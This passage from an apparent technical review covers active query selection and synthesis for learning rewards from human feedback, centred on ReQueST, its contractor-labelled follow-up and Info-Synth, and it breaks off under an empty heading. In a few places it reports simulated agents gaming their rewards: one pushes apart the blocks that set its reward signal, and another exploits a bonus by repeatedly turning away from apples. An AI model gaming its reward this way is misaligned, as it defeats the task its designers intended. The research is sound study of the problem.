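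Another response to the transfer problem is to choose the environment along with the query. *CRED* (2026) searches for environments and trajectories that together make an informative comparison, and reports more accurate rewards from fewer queries than earlier methods. This search adds computation, because the algorithm has to look for trajectories inside every environment it considers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) narrows the target without referring to policies, by steering comparisons towards features that remain underspecified in the reward. Because it still maximises information about reward weights, it could use queries on an underspecified feature that no good policy affects.

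### A medical test of the same idea

The most controlled recent comparison comes from medicine, where the policy is simple enough to compute without reinforcement learning. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) considers two drug treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and the newer dopamine agonists, which affect 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and hallucinations. In each query, a clinician sees two sets of outcomes and says which is better. For each kind of patient, the algorithm uses the answers to estimate Ψ, the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome under agonists to the outcome under levodopa. The policy is to give the agonist if Ψ is above one half.

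Giordani and colleagues use as their proxy the expected information gain about Ψ, averaged over the patients whose treatment is to be decided. They approximate Ψ as a linear function of the clinician's utility, which they model with a Gaussian process. A query then scores zero if its answer is uncorrelated with Ψ, however uncertain the model's prediction of that answer is. They compared this proxy with random queries, with BALD, and with EPIG, which targets the answers to individual comparisons between treated patients and controls. All four methods used the same utility model, so only the choice of queries differed. The table shows the mean squared error in Ψ, in thousandths, after 80 comparisons, averaged over 15 runs.

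| Difference between treatments | Random | BALD | EPIG | Information about Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

When the treatments differed mildly, the new proxy led to a treatment policy with about a third of the regret of EPIG's and a quarter of BALD's. When the treatments hardly differed, the three informed methods tied. The advantage of targeting the decision also shrank as labels accumulated. After 150 comparisons with a mild difference, the error was 0.3 for the new proxy and 0.4 for EPIG, though it was still 1.7 for BALD.

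Even this proxy differs from VOI, because it gives credit to queries that can't change a decision. If the model is sure that Ψ lies between 0.8 and 0.95 for some patients, their treatment is settled, but a query that narrows the range still earns credit. The clinician was also simulated, with a weighted sum of the outcomes as the utility, so the study didn't test the method on clinicians who disagree or contradict themselves. The method also has the same weakness as IDRL when circumstances change. Giordani and colleagues warn that it may learn preferences less accurately for groups that are rare in the target population, because it concentrates questions on that population.

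## ReQueST: synthesising hypothetical behaviour to ask about

A rule that selects queries can only choose from the candidates it has. If a robot has never driven into a ditch, its recorded trajectories contain no example of this for a human to label. Driving it into a ditch to get one would cause the accident that the reward model should prevent. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, call this the hardest version of the safe exploration problem, because the environment's dynamics and the unsafe states are both unknown.

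Reddy and colleagues introduced the ReQueST algorithm, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation. It constructs behaviour inside a learned model of the environment, so a person can label, for example, an imaginary drive into a ditch. IDRL and maximum regret concentrate labels on one known environment, while ReQueST tries to produce a reward model that still works when the system starts somewhere new.

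### How the algorithm works

ReQueST begins with a model that generates plausible starting states and a dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Training them requires trajectories but no reward labels, and the trajectories can come from random actions, safe demonstrations or records of past failures. When states are images, a variational autoencoder compresses each one into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. In the car-racing task of Reddy and colleagues, it reduces 12,288 pixel values to 32 numbers, so an optimiser has far fewer values to adjust.

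The person labels every step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. Four small neural networks learn to predict these labels. All four train on the full set of labels and differ only in their random seeds. The designer gives each category a fixed reward, and the predicted reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is the average over categories:

R(s, a, s′) = Σ P(c | s, a, s′) × R_c

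Here P(c | s, a, s′) is the mean of the four networks' probabilities for category c, and R_c is the reward for that category. In the navigation task, a good step earns 1, an unsafe step −10 and a neutral step 0. If a step has a 90 percent chance of being good and a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent does better by standing still. In car racing the rewards are 10, −1 and 0, to keep the car from driving too cautiously, so even a step with a 10 percent chance of being good and a 90 percent chance of being unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.1.

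These constants limit what the person can teach the system. In ReQueST's experiments, the person's labels show which states are unsafe, but the designer decides how bad an unsafe state is. The comparisons in earlier sections, by contrast, revealed how someone trades one feature against another, such as speed against distance from other cars.

The first labels come from a few demonstrations, which don't have to be good. In each round, the algorithm synthesises trajectories that score highly on its acquisition functions, collects labels for their steps, and retrains the four networks on all the labels so far. Some queries show the behaviour that the reward model currently rates highest and lowest, so the person can see what the model has learned before any system acts on it. The person decides when to stop, and Reddy and colleagues suggest doing so once those ratings look right and the queries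 with the most disagreement between the networks are ambiguous to the person too.

The system then uses the two learned models to search for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over the next 50 steps in car racing, or 500 in navigation, and replans as it goes. This method, model predictive control, needs no separately trained policy, so a new label changes the system's behaviour as soon as the reward model has been trained on it.

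### Four scores for different mistakes

ReQueST uses four acquisition functions and synthesises separate queries for each, instead of combining them into one score.

| Score | Behaviour the optimiser looks for | What a label can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The four networks' predictions differ most | Uncertainty that comes from too few labels |
| Highest predicted reward | The reward model rates it best | High ratings for bad behaviour, which lead to reward hacking |
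| Lowest predicted reward | The reward model rates it worst | A shortage of unsafe examples |
| Novelty | It lies far from all labelled behaviour | Confident predictions with no labels nearby |

The disagreement score is the average KL divergence of each network's prediction from the mean prediction, and it estimates expected information gain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* calls this quantity the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

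Disagreement alone might not be enough, because ensemble members can share a mistake, as the language model experiments suggested. Suppose each point on a map is either in the goal, with a reward of 1, or on neutral ground, with a reward of 0. At point X, which is actually neutral, all four networks give the goal a probability of 0.95. The disagreement score is zero, but a search for the highest predicted reward can find X because its predicted reward is 0.95. At point Y, in a corner of the map, all four networks confidently predict neutral ground, but a search for novelty would favour Y because no labelled point is nearby.

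In ReQueST's navigation task, the demonstrations started in the lower left of a square and ended in a goal region a little further up and to the right. From the labels on these demonstrations, the reward model extrapolated that going still further up and right was good. The first queries synthesised to maximise predicted reward therefore fell in the upper right corner, far beyond the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and after a few more rounds queries of this kind clustered inside the goal region. An agent trained on the uncorrected reward model could have headed for the corner instead.

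In their abstract, Reddy and colleagues say they maximise proxies for the value of information (VOI), without singling out one score. Leike and Reddy link only disagreement to VOI and give the other three scores separate purposes. But Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), including Leike, also treat highest and lowest predicted reward as VOI proxies in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, a later test of ReQueST with human contractors.

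None of the four scores estimates how much a label would improve the system's behaviour. Highest predicted reward probably comes closest, because it finds roughly what the planner would do under the current reward model. The plan changes if the person labels that behaviour unsafe, but a label of good adds little because the plan stays the same. Lowest predicted reward finds behaviour that the planner already avoids, so the expected answer has no immediate effect on the plan. These labels help indirectly by giving the networks more examples of unsafe states. Novelty doesn't depend on the reward, so choosing queries by it could use up labels on states the system will never reach.

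The labels in a long query can also overlap. A car-racing query has 50 steps, so it is a batch of 50 labels, and a score that sums disagreement over the steps counts the same information repeatedly. The queries that maximised disagreement showed the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. This keeps an ambiguous picture on screen for many steps, which raises the total score, but the fiftieth label probably adds little to the first few. BatchBALD's joint calculation would discount the repetition but require much more computation.

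### Realism against information

A synthesised query also has to resemble something that could happen. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory τ that maximises:

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

J is one of the four scores, and p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the models of starting states and dynamics. The constant λ sets the weight on realism. The optimiser can adjust every state and action in the trajectory, so a state need not follow from the one before it. A jump that is unlikely under the dynamics model lowers log p(τ), but the optimiser makes it if it raises J by more than the penalty.

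A small example shows how strongly λ matters. Suppose the dynamics model predicts the next position with a standard deviation σ, and the score J rises by g for every unit that the position moves away from the prediction. Moving it by d changes the objective by:

g × d − λ × d² / (2σ²)

This is greatest when d = gσ²/λ. With g = 2 and σ = 0.1, the best displacement is 0.02/λ. If λ = 1, the optimiser moves the position by 0.02, a fifth of a standard deviation, and a person would see nothing odd. If λ = 0.01, it moves the position by 2 units, or 20 standard deviations, which the real system would essentially never do. If λ = 0, the displacement has no limit.

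The other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, is to make every trajectory follow the dynamics model. The optimiser then chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model fills in the remaining states. The resulting queries are feasible according to the learned model, but that model can be wrong. For images, the queries are still somewhat constrained even at λ = 0, because the optimiser adjusts the compressed representation and the autoencoder turns the result into an image.

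The best λ also depends on the units of the score. If a designer multiplied J by 10, λ would have to rise tenfold to produce the same queries. But Reddy and colleagues found that one value generally worked well for all four scores within a task.

### Three simulated tasks

The experiments used a program in place of a person and covered three tasks, with three random seeds for each. The simplest task is to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. In the navigation task, an agent in a unit square has to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. Car Racing is a top-down video game in which the car should cover new stretches of road and keep off the grass.

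| | Digits | Navigation | Car Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One image | One step to a chosen point | 50 steps of driving |
| Training environment | Digits 5 to 9 | Start in the lower left corner | Racing tracks |
| Test environment | Digits 0 to 4 | Start in the upper right corner | Same as training |
| Scores used | Disagreement, novelty | All four | All four |
| λ | 0.1 for disagreement, 0.01 for novelty | 0 | ∞ |
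| Labels in the longest runs, roughly | 1,500 | 400 | 25,000 |

The paper counts each labelled step as a query, so 25,000 labels in Car Racing correspond to about 500 clips. In the digits task, the label is the digit, which the networks predict directly. Choosing queries for the highest or lowest predicted reward isn't useful there, because the system makes a single classification and collects no reward over time.

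The main baselines were limited to queries about behaviour in the training environment. One used trajectories of random actions. Another used trajectories planned with the current reward model, much as Christiano and colleagues' method draws clips from the policy during training. In the digits task, the baseline used random images from the training environment.

ReQueST's advantage was largest in navigation. Its reward model classified every unsafe state in the evaluation data as unsafe, although no agent had entered the trap during training. Agents using the baselines' reward models often ended up in the trap and never reached the goal. ReQueST's reward model also misclassified a smaller share of neutral and unsafe states as good, and a planner can exploit such errors.

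The charts in Leike and Reddy's account show that ReQueST's crash rate fell from about 90 percent to almost zero as it received more labels, while the baselines' crash rates stayed between 70 and 90 percent. ReQueST's success rate mostly fluctuated between 60 and 80 percent. An agent that neither crashes nor succeeds has run out of time before reaching the goal. ReQueST had therefore learned to avoid the trap more reliably than to complete the task.

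In Car Racing, the average reward with ReQueST peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. Reddy and colleagues explain that the baselines' queries lacked variety and rarely showed unsafe states, so their reward models could not tell the three categories apart. With ReQueST, the car also drove faster and covered more new road than in the cautious demonstrations the reward model started from.

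In the digit classification task, ReQueST classified the test images far more accurately than the baseline. But the baseline's images showed only the digits 5 to 9, and the test images showed only 0 to 4. A classifier cannot learn which images people call a 3 without examples of a 3, so no selection from those images could have helped the baseline.

### Random draws from the same model

Unlike the baselines, ReQueST could leave the training environment, and it optimised its four scores. To separate the effects of these two differences, Reddy and colleagues added baselines that drew random queries from outside the limits of ordinary behaviour in training. For digits, the queries were images from the autoencoder's general distribution; for navigation, points spread evenly across the square; and for Car Racing, trajectories that the dynamics model produced from random actions.

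ReQueST still needed fewer labels, but its advantage varied by task. In Car Racing it was large throughout the first 8,000 labels. In the other two tasks, the only reported advantage was faster learning over the first 500 labels. Most of ReQueST's advantage over the original baselines in those two tasks therefore seems to come from access to a wider range of queries rather than from choosing carefully among them.

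In the navigation comparison, Reddy and colleagues measured how accurately the reward model classified points spread evenly over the square, and the random baseline drew its queries from the same even spread. Random labels are usually hard to beat when they match the test exactly, but ReQueST learned faster. This supports asking near the edges of the goal and the trap, where the disagreement queries clustered, because one label there can correct predictions that a label in the middle of empty ground would leave unchanged.

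This comparison is also limited, because classification accuracy counts an error in a remote corner the same as an error beside the goal. The digits comparison measured the probability the model gave to the correct labels. Only the Car Racing test measured how the system behaved when using the learned reward, and it also gave the strongest result.

### Which scores contributed

Reddy and colleagues tested how much each score contributed by removing one at a time and running the method with the rest. The contributions differed between the tasks and, for digits, also changed as labels accumulated.

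Removing disagreement hurt performance in both digits and navigation. In navigation, removing any one of the other three scores made no difference, but they may still have been useful, because removing scores one at a time cannot detect overlap between scores. For instance, highest predicted reward and disagreement both direct queries towards the goal, so one can fill in when the other is missing.

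Novelty queries helped with digits at first, but after enough labels the method learned faster without them. They were far from the labelled images by the algorithm's measure of distance, but they looked like grainy versions of the same few digits. The distance between compressed images is itself a proxy for difference, and a strong optimiser can increase that distance without producing anything new. The disagreement queries were better, and looked like coherent digits that could be read in more than one way.

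In Car Racing, the queries that minimised predicted reward mattered most. They showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible, which gave the reward model examples of unsafe driving that random actions and demonstrations rarely provided. The novelty queries showed the car standing still. This was unusual because the car was moving in most of the labelled trajectories, but 50 steps of a stationary car gave the reward model little information about driving.

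Information gain therefore did not explain the best result in the most complex task. The reward model needed more examples of a rare category, and a simple search for predicted failures supplied them. Reddy and colleagues say that disagreement is useful where a model can estimate its uncertainty accurately, which was easier with digits and points on a map than with images of a racetrack. This fits the evidence that the reliability of information gain and disagreement depends on the accuracy of the posterior used to compute them.

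### How realistic the queries should be

The best value of λ also differed between tasks. For digits, accuracy was highest at an intermediate value, which let the images become somewhat unrealistic. The effect was modest, with accuracy staying between roughly 88 and 96 percent across the range of values.

In navigation, λ = 0 was essential, but the task's design made this almost inevitable. Each query was a single step from the lower left corner, and the agent could move at most 0.01 per step. A realistic query could therefore reach less than 0.01% of the square, while λ = 0 let the step end anywhere, including inside the trap. Reddy and colleagues tested only λ = 0 and λ = ∞ in this task, and they describe it as a sanity check in which they expected λ = 0 to succeed and λ = ∞ to fail.

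The result doesn't show that unrealistic behaviour is necessary for learning about distant hazards. An agent moving at full speed could reach any point in the square within about 140 steps. With queries that long, the optimiser could have synthesised a realistic journey into the trap. Longer queries would have needed more labels and a harder search, but nobody would have had to judge an impossible jump.

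Car Racing gave the opposite result. When the optimiser could adjust the states freely, its trajectories were incomprehensible, even at high values of λ. Reddy and colleagues then restricted it in two ways. Every query had to start from a real image, and each later state had to be a blend of five predictions from the dynamics model. The optimiser could choose the proportions of the blend, but incurred a penalty if they differed from the model's own. These restrictions made the queries easier to understand, but the version that followed the dynamics model exactly (λ = ∞) still earned the most reward.

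Clips on the project page of Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show how the queries changed when the optimiser had more freedom. Most of the informative queries resembled the realistic ones but went further in maximising the score. The novelty query changed completely. The car stood still under the realistic settings, but under the informative ones it headed for the white void beyond the edge of the map. The void was unlike the labelled data, but a label for it would not have helped the car to drive.

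Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to the shift between training and test environments. In digits and navigation, the system would face states that were missing from the training environment, so it was worth making queries less realistic to cover them. In Car Racing the two environments were the same, so unrealistic queries offered little benefit, and they were also harder to judge. But the three tasks also differ in the type of state, query length and the quality of the dynamics model, and three tasks are too few to tell which difference mattered.

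### How far the results extend

The shift between environments accounts for much of ReQueST's success. When Reddy and colleagues evaluated the navigation and digits reward models in the training environment instead, ReQueST did only as well as the baselines or worse. Real trajectories from that environment already included the states that mattered, while ReQueST used some of its labels on states the system would not meet. A designer who expects no change of environment might therefore do better with ordinary queries.

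Synthesising behaviour can help even without a shift between the training and test environments. In Car Racing the two environments matched, but ReQueST still outperformed the baselines because their data contained so few unsafe states. Synthesis seems to help when the available data lack something the reward model needs, either because the environment will change or because the important events are rare.

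The two tasks with a shift also favoured synthesis by design. Leike and Reddy state that they introduced the shift in navigation on purpose. Agents that started in the lower left corner found the goal nearby and had no reason to explore the area around the trap. The test then started them in the opposite corner, with the trap between them and the goal. This shows that synthesis can find a hazard that ordinary exploration misses, but not how often real changes of environment look like this.

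In the digit experiment, the autoencoder was trained on images of all ten digits, including the five missing from the baseline's data. The authors acknowledge that this allowed ReQueST to synthesise the missing digits. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can find and label categories that its generative model already covers. A robot's designer may not have such a model. If no trajectory in the data shows ice, a dynamics model cannot reliably predict how a car behaves on it, however informative a query about ice would be.

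The navigation task avoided this difficulty because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand instead of learning them. They also set λ = 0, so the task only required choosing points on a map to label. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning (2022)* similarly simplified ReQueST when using it as a baseline, replacing the learned dynamics with the physics simulator and reducing each query to one step. Such tests can compare acquisition functions, but they leave out learning the dynamics, which is the hardest step in practice.

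The same gap affects the claim about safety. ReQueST visits no unsafe states while it collects labels, but someone has to gather the data for the dynamics model first. Random exploration can enter unsafe states. The paper acknowledges this, and argues that one dynamics model can serve many later tasks, so the data need not be collected again for each, and that safe demonstrations could replace random exploration. Neither argument helps if a single accident is unacceptable and the safe demonstrations never come near the hazard.

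Programs produced all the labels in the 2020 paper. For digits, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the whole labelled dataset returned a digit for every image, even blurred ones that a person might have called unreadable. In Car Racing, a program classified each image as new road, old road or grass. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, argue that simulated labels are unsuitable for this kind of experiment because the game's true reward function does not correspond to states inside a learned model. A program cannot get the right label for an imagined frame from the game, because the game did not produce that frame.

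### A rebuilt version with a human labeller

In an earlier paper, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the same group (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues) rebuilt ReQueST for Car Racing and had a person supply the labels. They compared it with a simpler way to obtain queries, in which the person drives the car inside the learned model for a few minutes, occasionally going off the road on purpose, and then labels clips from these drives. Both methods used the same dynamics model and three categories, so the main difference was whether ReQueST or the person produced the behaviour.

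The clips from human driving led to higher rewards than ReQueST's clips at every number of labels. They were also more varied, with a diversity score of 25.6 against 14.4 for ReQueST's clips, which formed tight clusters. The person needed about five minutes to drive ten episodes. ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to synthesise a single 50-step clip, and the person had to wait for it because each clip depended on the labels for earlier ones. The paper reports that the best ReQueST model used 2,205 labels in the text but 3,675 in a table. At that speed, 2,205 labels would mean about two and a half hours of waiting, and 3,675 would mean about four hours.

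At the same speed, the 25,000 labels in the original Car Racing experiment would take about 27 hours to synthesise. At the measured average of 1.66 seconds each, labelling them would take the person another 11 or 12 hours. Faster computers would shorten the synthesis time but not the labelling time. Neither was apparent with the simulated user, because a program labels instantly and no person had to wait for the queries.

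The comparison relies mainly on one labeller, a reimplementation of ReQueST, and a game that most people can play with the arrow keys. Kazantzidis and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can't fly a helicopter could still label imagined crashes but could not produce useful flights. In Car Racing, though, the result is consistent with the finding that lowest predicted reward was the most useful score. The reward model needed examples of driving on grass, and a person who knew this could supply them without an acquisition function.

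Another alternative keeps the learned dynamics model but takes its queries from planning. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models (2023)* asks people to compare trajectories that its planner generates while searching for good actions, so the candidates improve as the reward model does. The paper contrasts this with ReQueST, which plans with the learned reward only after labelling. ReQueST's highest-reward queries already optimise the reward learned so far, so the two methods differ less than this contrast suggests. But reusing the planner's trajectories avoids a separate optimisation for every query and draws the queries from behaviour the planner is already evaluating.

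## Keeping synthesised queries answerable and relevant

Synthesis can supply kinds of comparison that the data lack, as well as rare events. Suppose a company has thousands of recorded comparisons between car rides, and in every pair one ride is both faster and more comfortable. Passengers always choose that ride, whether they care mostly about speed or comfort, so no rule for selecting from these records can reveal how they would trade one for the other. Asking them to choose between a fast, less comfortable ride and a slower, more comfortable one would start to reveal this.

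### What freely chosen comparisons can teach

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove this formally in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. They study rewards that are weighted sums of m known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A passive learner receives pairs from a fixed source, while an active learner can construct any pair. For some sources, no passive algorithm can recover the weights from any finite number of comparisons, even if every answer is correct. The proof uses pairs like the rides above, in which one option is better on every feature.

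The same passive learner can still predict answers to new pairs from its source. If the answers contain no errors, the number of comparisons it needs to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new pairs is roughly proportional to m/ε. In the example of the rides, a reward model could predict every held-out comparison correctly without having learned anything about the weights, so its test accuracy would not reveal the problem.

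The active learner works by binary search. With two features, let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on comfort. The algorithm offers a ride that is a units faster than another and b units less comfortable. The passenger takes it if w × a is greater than (1 − w) × b, which means w is above b / (a + b). The algorithm can test any threshold by choosing a and b, and each answer halves the range in which w can lie. Ten answers shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original width. With more features, the algorithm repeats the search in m − 1 directions, so the number of queries grows as m log(√m / ε), where ε is now the permitted error in the weights. For ten features and an error of 0.01, it needs roughly 70 answers.

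Errors greatly increase the number of questions the search needs, because it soon reaches pairs that are almost tied. Ge and colleagues handle this by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. The number of repetitions is proportional to 1 / (p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the two options differ in reward by ε / √(m − 1). Under the Bradley-Terry model, with m = 5 features and an error of ε = 0.1, that difference is 0.05 and p is about 51.2 percent, so 1 / (p − ½)² is about 6,400. This method also assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, but a person asked the same question twice will probably give the same answer.

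Noise can help the passive learner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing the worse option depends on how much worse it is, so even one-sided pairs give some information about the weights if there are enough of them. Ge and colleagues cite an earlier result that maximum likelihood recovers the weights efficiently under this model when the features in the data vary enough. The impossibility result therefore applies to learners that can't rely on a particular model of human error.

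The active result also requires a reward that is linear in known features, and a way to find an item with any feature values the algorithm specifies. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that such items may be uninterpretable. Finding a ride with a given speed is easy, but an arbitrary combination of feature values may not correspond to any picture or sentence a person could judge.

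### When people cannot answer

Much of query synthesis's bad reputation comes from a 1992 experiment by Eric Baum and Kevin Lang, which Bary (2015) describes in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*. The task was to find a boundary between images of two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 7, starting from one example of each. An algorithm that Baum had published the year before searches along the line between two such examples for the point where the label changes. Using it directly would have meant flashing one intermediate image after another and asking for a label each time. Baum and Lang expected people to make many mistakes at this, so they instead let people scan through the images with a mouse and click on the one that seemed to be at the edge of recognisability.

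With these answers, the algorithm did worse than a rule that asked nothing and placed the boundary halfway between the two examples, at right angles to the line joining them. It also did worse than three standard learning algorithms that received additional labelled digits. The only method that did worse was a boundary through the midpoint with a random orientation. Baum and Lang suggested that the question lay outside the range of human competence. People can recognise a 5 or a 7, but they have no settled opinion about which image in between stops being a 5, which is all the algorithm asked about.

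Many researchers concluded that synthesised queries are useless in practice. Bary objects that the experiment tested one peculiar question, and that the algorithm didn't use ordinary labelled examples, which it could have combined with the queries. Bary's remedy is to keep each query close to a real example, which Awasthi and colleagues formalised in 2012. In the strictest version, the algorithm may change only one feature of an example it has already seen, such as one word in a sentence. Bary proves, under a standard type of complexity assumption, that even these queries make some otherwise hard problems learnable. In an experiment on the sentiment of tweets, people gave extra information in a way that resembled such queries, and the classifier did better with fewer examples. The restriction also limits which queries can be synthesised, since a drive into a ditch is rarely one small change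 away from a safe drive.

Better generative models offer another remedy. *Generative Adversarial Active Learning* (2017) synthesised uncertain images with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017) used such tools for a task close to Baum and Lang's. Ten people marked where the category changed in lines of generated images, with ten lines from each of three datasets. Their answers were fairly consistent for handwritten digits and most consistent for photographs of house numbers, where they agreed in rejecting only one line. On a dataset of shoes and bags, they saw no change in half of the lines, and the paper suggests that its image model may have been poorly trained. People can evidently mark a boundary if the images are good enough, though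 consistent answers aren't necessarily correct.

Synthesised text has also worked with a real annotator. In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, Schumann and Rehbein (2019) found that it could beat other selection strategies on a sentiment task when they compared the strategies by annotation time. Time is a fairer measure here than the number of labels because it reflects the effort of reading awkward sentences.

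### Why optimisation finds bad questions

An acquisition function only estimates how useful a query will be, and the candidate with the highest estimate is more likely than most to be overestimated. Suppose the real usefulness of candidate queries follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scoring of 16 candidates then has an average score of about 2.5, but half of this is error, so its real usefulness averages about 1.25.

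Suppose the candidates also include 16 strange ones, unlike anything in the training data, for which the error has a standard deviation of 3. The best of these scores 5.6 on average, but its true usefulness averages only a tenth of that, 0.56. The algorithm will usually choose the strange candidate, although it is less than half as useful. A larger search finds higher scores among the strange candidates, but most of the increase is error.

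The score can also be wrong because it relies on a model of how the person answers. Suppose two plausible reward models disagree about two nonsensical trajectories, with one rating A 10 units above B and the other rating B 10 units above A. According to the Bradley-Terry model, a person would choose almost without error in either case, so the expected information gain is nearly one bit. In fact, the person sees two meaningless clips and picks one at random. The answer contains no information, but the algorithm still shifts the odds between the two reward models by a factor of about 22,000, so an unanswerable query can do more harm than just wasting a question.

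ReQueST limits this by penalising unlikely trajectories or forbidding them. Both approaches depend on a learned dynamics model, so it matters whether people can make sense of its output.

### ReQueST with human contractors

Rahtz and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional arena that the agent saw from a first-person view. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward signal, so an agent that bumped into the blocks tampered with its own reward.

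Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to be thorough but stay safe. The dynamics model was trained on their 15,000 trajectories. Contractors then judged 50-frame clips generated by the model, using the mouse to draw a curve whose height showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. These reward sketches took 10 hours. The first 500 clips showed random actions. An optimiser constructed the other 200, half to maximise predicted reward and half to minimise it. It could change only the actions, so every clip followed the learned dynamics.

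On these figures, better queries could have saved little time. Halving the number of sketches would have cut the total from 170 hours to 165, or by 3 percent. Query selection would matter more for a second task in the same arena, because the dynamics model would already exist.

In the version with the cliff, ReQueST's agent ate about two of the three apples, compared with one for random actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that received the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes contractors made while recording trajectories. In the version with the blocks, the ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples, and only ReQueST's agent could do the task.

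Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the procedure without the trajectories that contained accidents, and the agent was about as safe as before. This partly answers the worry that safe demonstrations can't teach a dynamics model about hazards. The contractors had walked close to the edge without falling, so the reward model could learn to avoid getting close. But with some hazards, safe turns into unsafe almost at once. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor.

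The design doesn't isolate the benefit of the optimised clips. That would have required an agent trained on the 500 random clips alone, and preferably another trained on 700 random clips. The paper reports results for different fractions of the sketches, and performance levelled off at about 250, but this test used both kinds of clip. A few dozen optimised clips may have been essential, or a few hundred random ones may have been enough.

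The form of the labels made a clearer difference. When the original ReQueST's three categories replaced sketches, the agent barely ate one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the "good" label had very few examples. Sketches also allowed credit for every step towards an apple.

People could answer most queries, but apples flickered in and out of view and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a zero both when a clip was too blurry to follow and when no apple was in view, so the reward model's training data didn't distinguish unreadable clips from clips with nothing of interest. A blurred clip of a walk towards the cliff would have trained the model to treat the cliff as harmless. Leaving unreadable frames out of the training data would have avoided this.

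The queries were also not always relevant to what the agent did. A reward model's error on held-out sketches predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the clips covered different states from those the agent later visited. Rahtz and colleagues eventually chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application.

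To make the agent finish its apples, the designers added a bonus for moments when predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent learned to exploit the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and repeating. The optimiser that constructed the queries maximised the learned reward without the bonus, so nothing in its objective favoured this behaviour. Queries can expose reward hacking more reliably if the optimiser maximises the same total reward as the agent.

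### A response model for difficult comparisons

Instead of restricting the search, a designer can tell the algorithm which comparisons people find hard. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical, and also when they are so different that they have no common ground. Their method, Info-Synth, represents every item as a point in space and the user as another point w, the ideal item. The user prefers whichever item is closer to w. If D(p) and D(q) are the squared distances from w to items p and q, and F is the logistic function, then:

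P(p preferred to q) = F( (D(q) − D(p)) / (σ √(D(p)² + D(q)²)) )

The constant σ sets the amount of noise. The usual Bradley-Terry version has a constant instead of the square root, so the predicted reliability keeps rising as the items move apart.

Suppose a passenger's ideal cabin temperature is 21 degrees, the car's current estimate is 20, and σ is 0.25. If the car offers 19.9 or 20.1 degrees, the formula gives a 75 percent chance that the passenger picks the option closer to 21. If it offers 19 or 21, the chance rises to 98 percent. If it offers 10 or 30, the chance is 75 percent again, because both are far from 21.

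However, the formula doesn't quite match its description, because it depends on how far each item is from the ideal and not directly on the distance between the items. If one option is exactly 21 degrees, the formula predicts 98 percent reliability whatever the alternative is, so the passenger would choose as reliably between 21 and 21.01 degrees as between 21 and 30. The model captures how hard it is to choose between two bad options better than how hard it is to tell two good ones apart.

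Info-Synth then constructs the pair with the highest expected information gain. It treats the posterior over w as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The label's entropy is greatest when both answers are equally likely, which happens if the midpoint of the two items is μ. The entropy that would remain if w were known is smallest when someone with a known ideal would answer predictably. To find the direction that achieves this, Nadagouda and colleagues maximise the average size of the expression inside F. The best direction is v, the principal eigenvector of Σ, along which the algorithm is least certain about the ideal. The ideal query is therefore:

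p = μ + r v and q = μ − r v

The distance r has no exact formula, so the algorithm finds it by a one-dimensional numerical search. A rough guide is the square root of the total variance, so the two items move closer together as the posterior narrows. If the car's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 for the ideal temperature and 1 for the music volume, in comparable units, the main axis is temperature. The rough guide gives r = √5, or about 2.2, so the car would offer a choice between 17.8 and 22.2 degrees at the same volume.

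This construction takes on the order of S × d² operations, where S is the number of posterior samples and d is the number of dimensions. Scoring P pairs takes on the order of P × S × d. A set of 500 items contains 124,750 pairs, so in 10 dimensions scoring every pair takes about 12,000 times as many operations as the construction, ignoring constants. But like other methods that maximise information gain, Info-Synth can produce queries about preferences that don't affect any decision.

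### From an ideal query to real items

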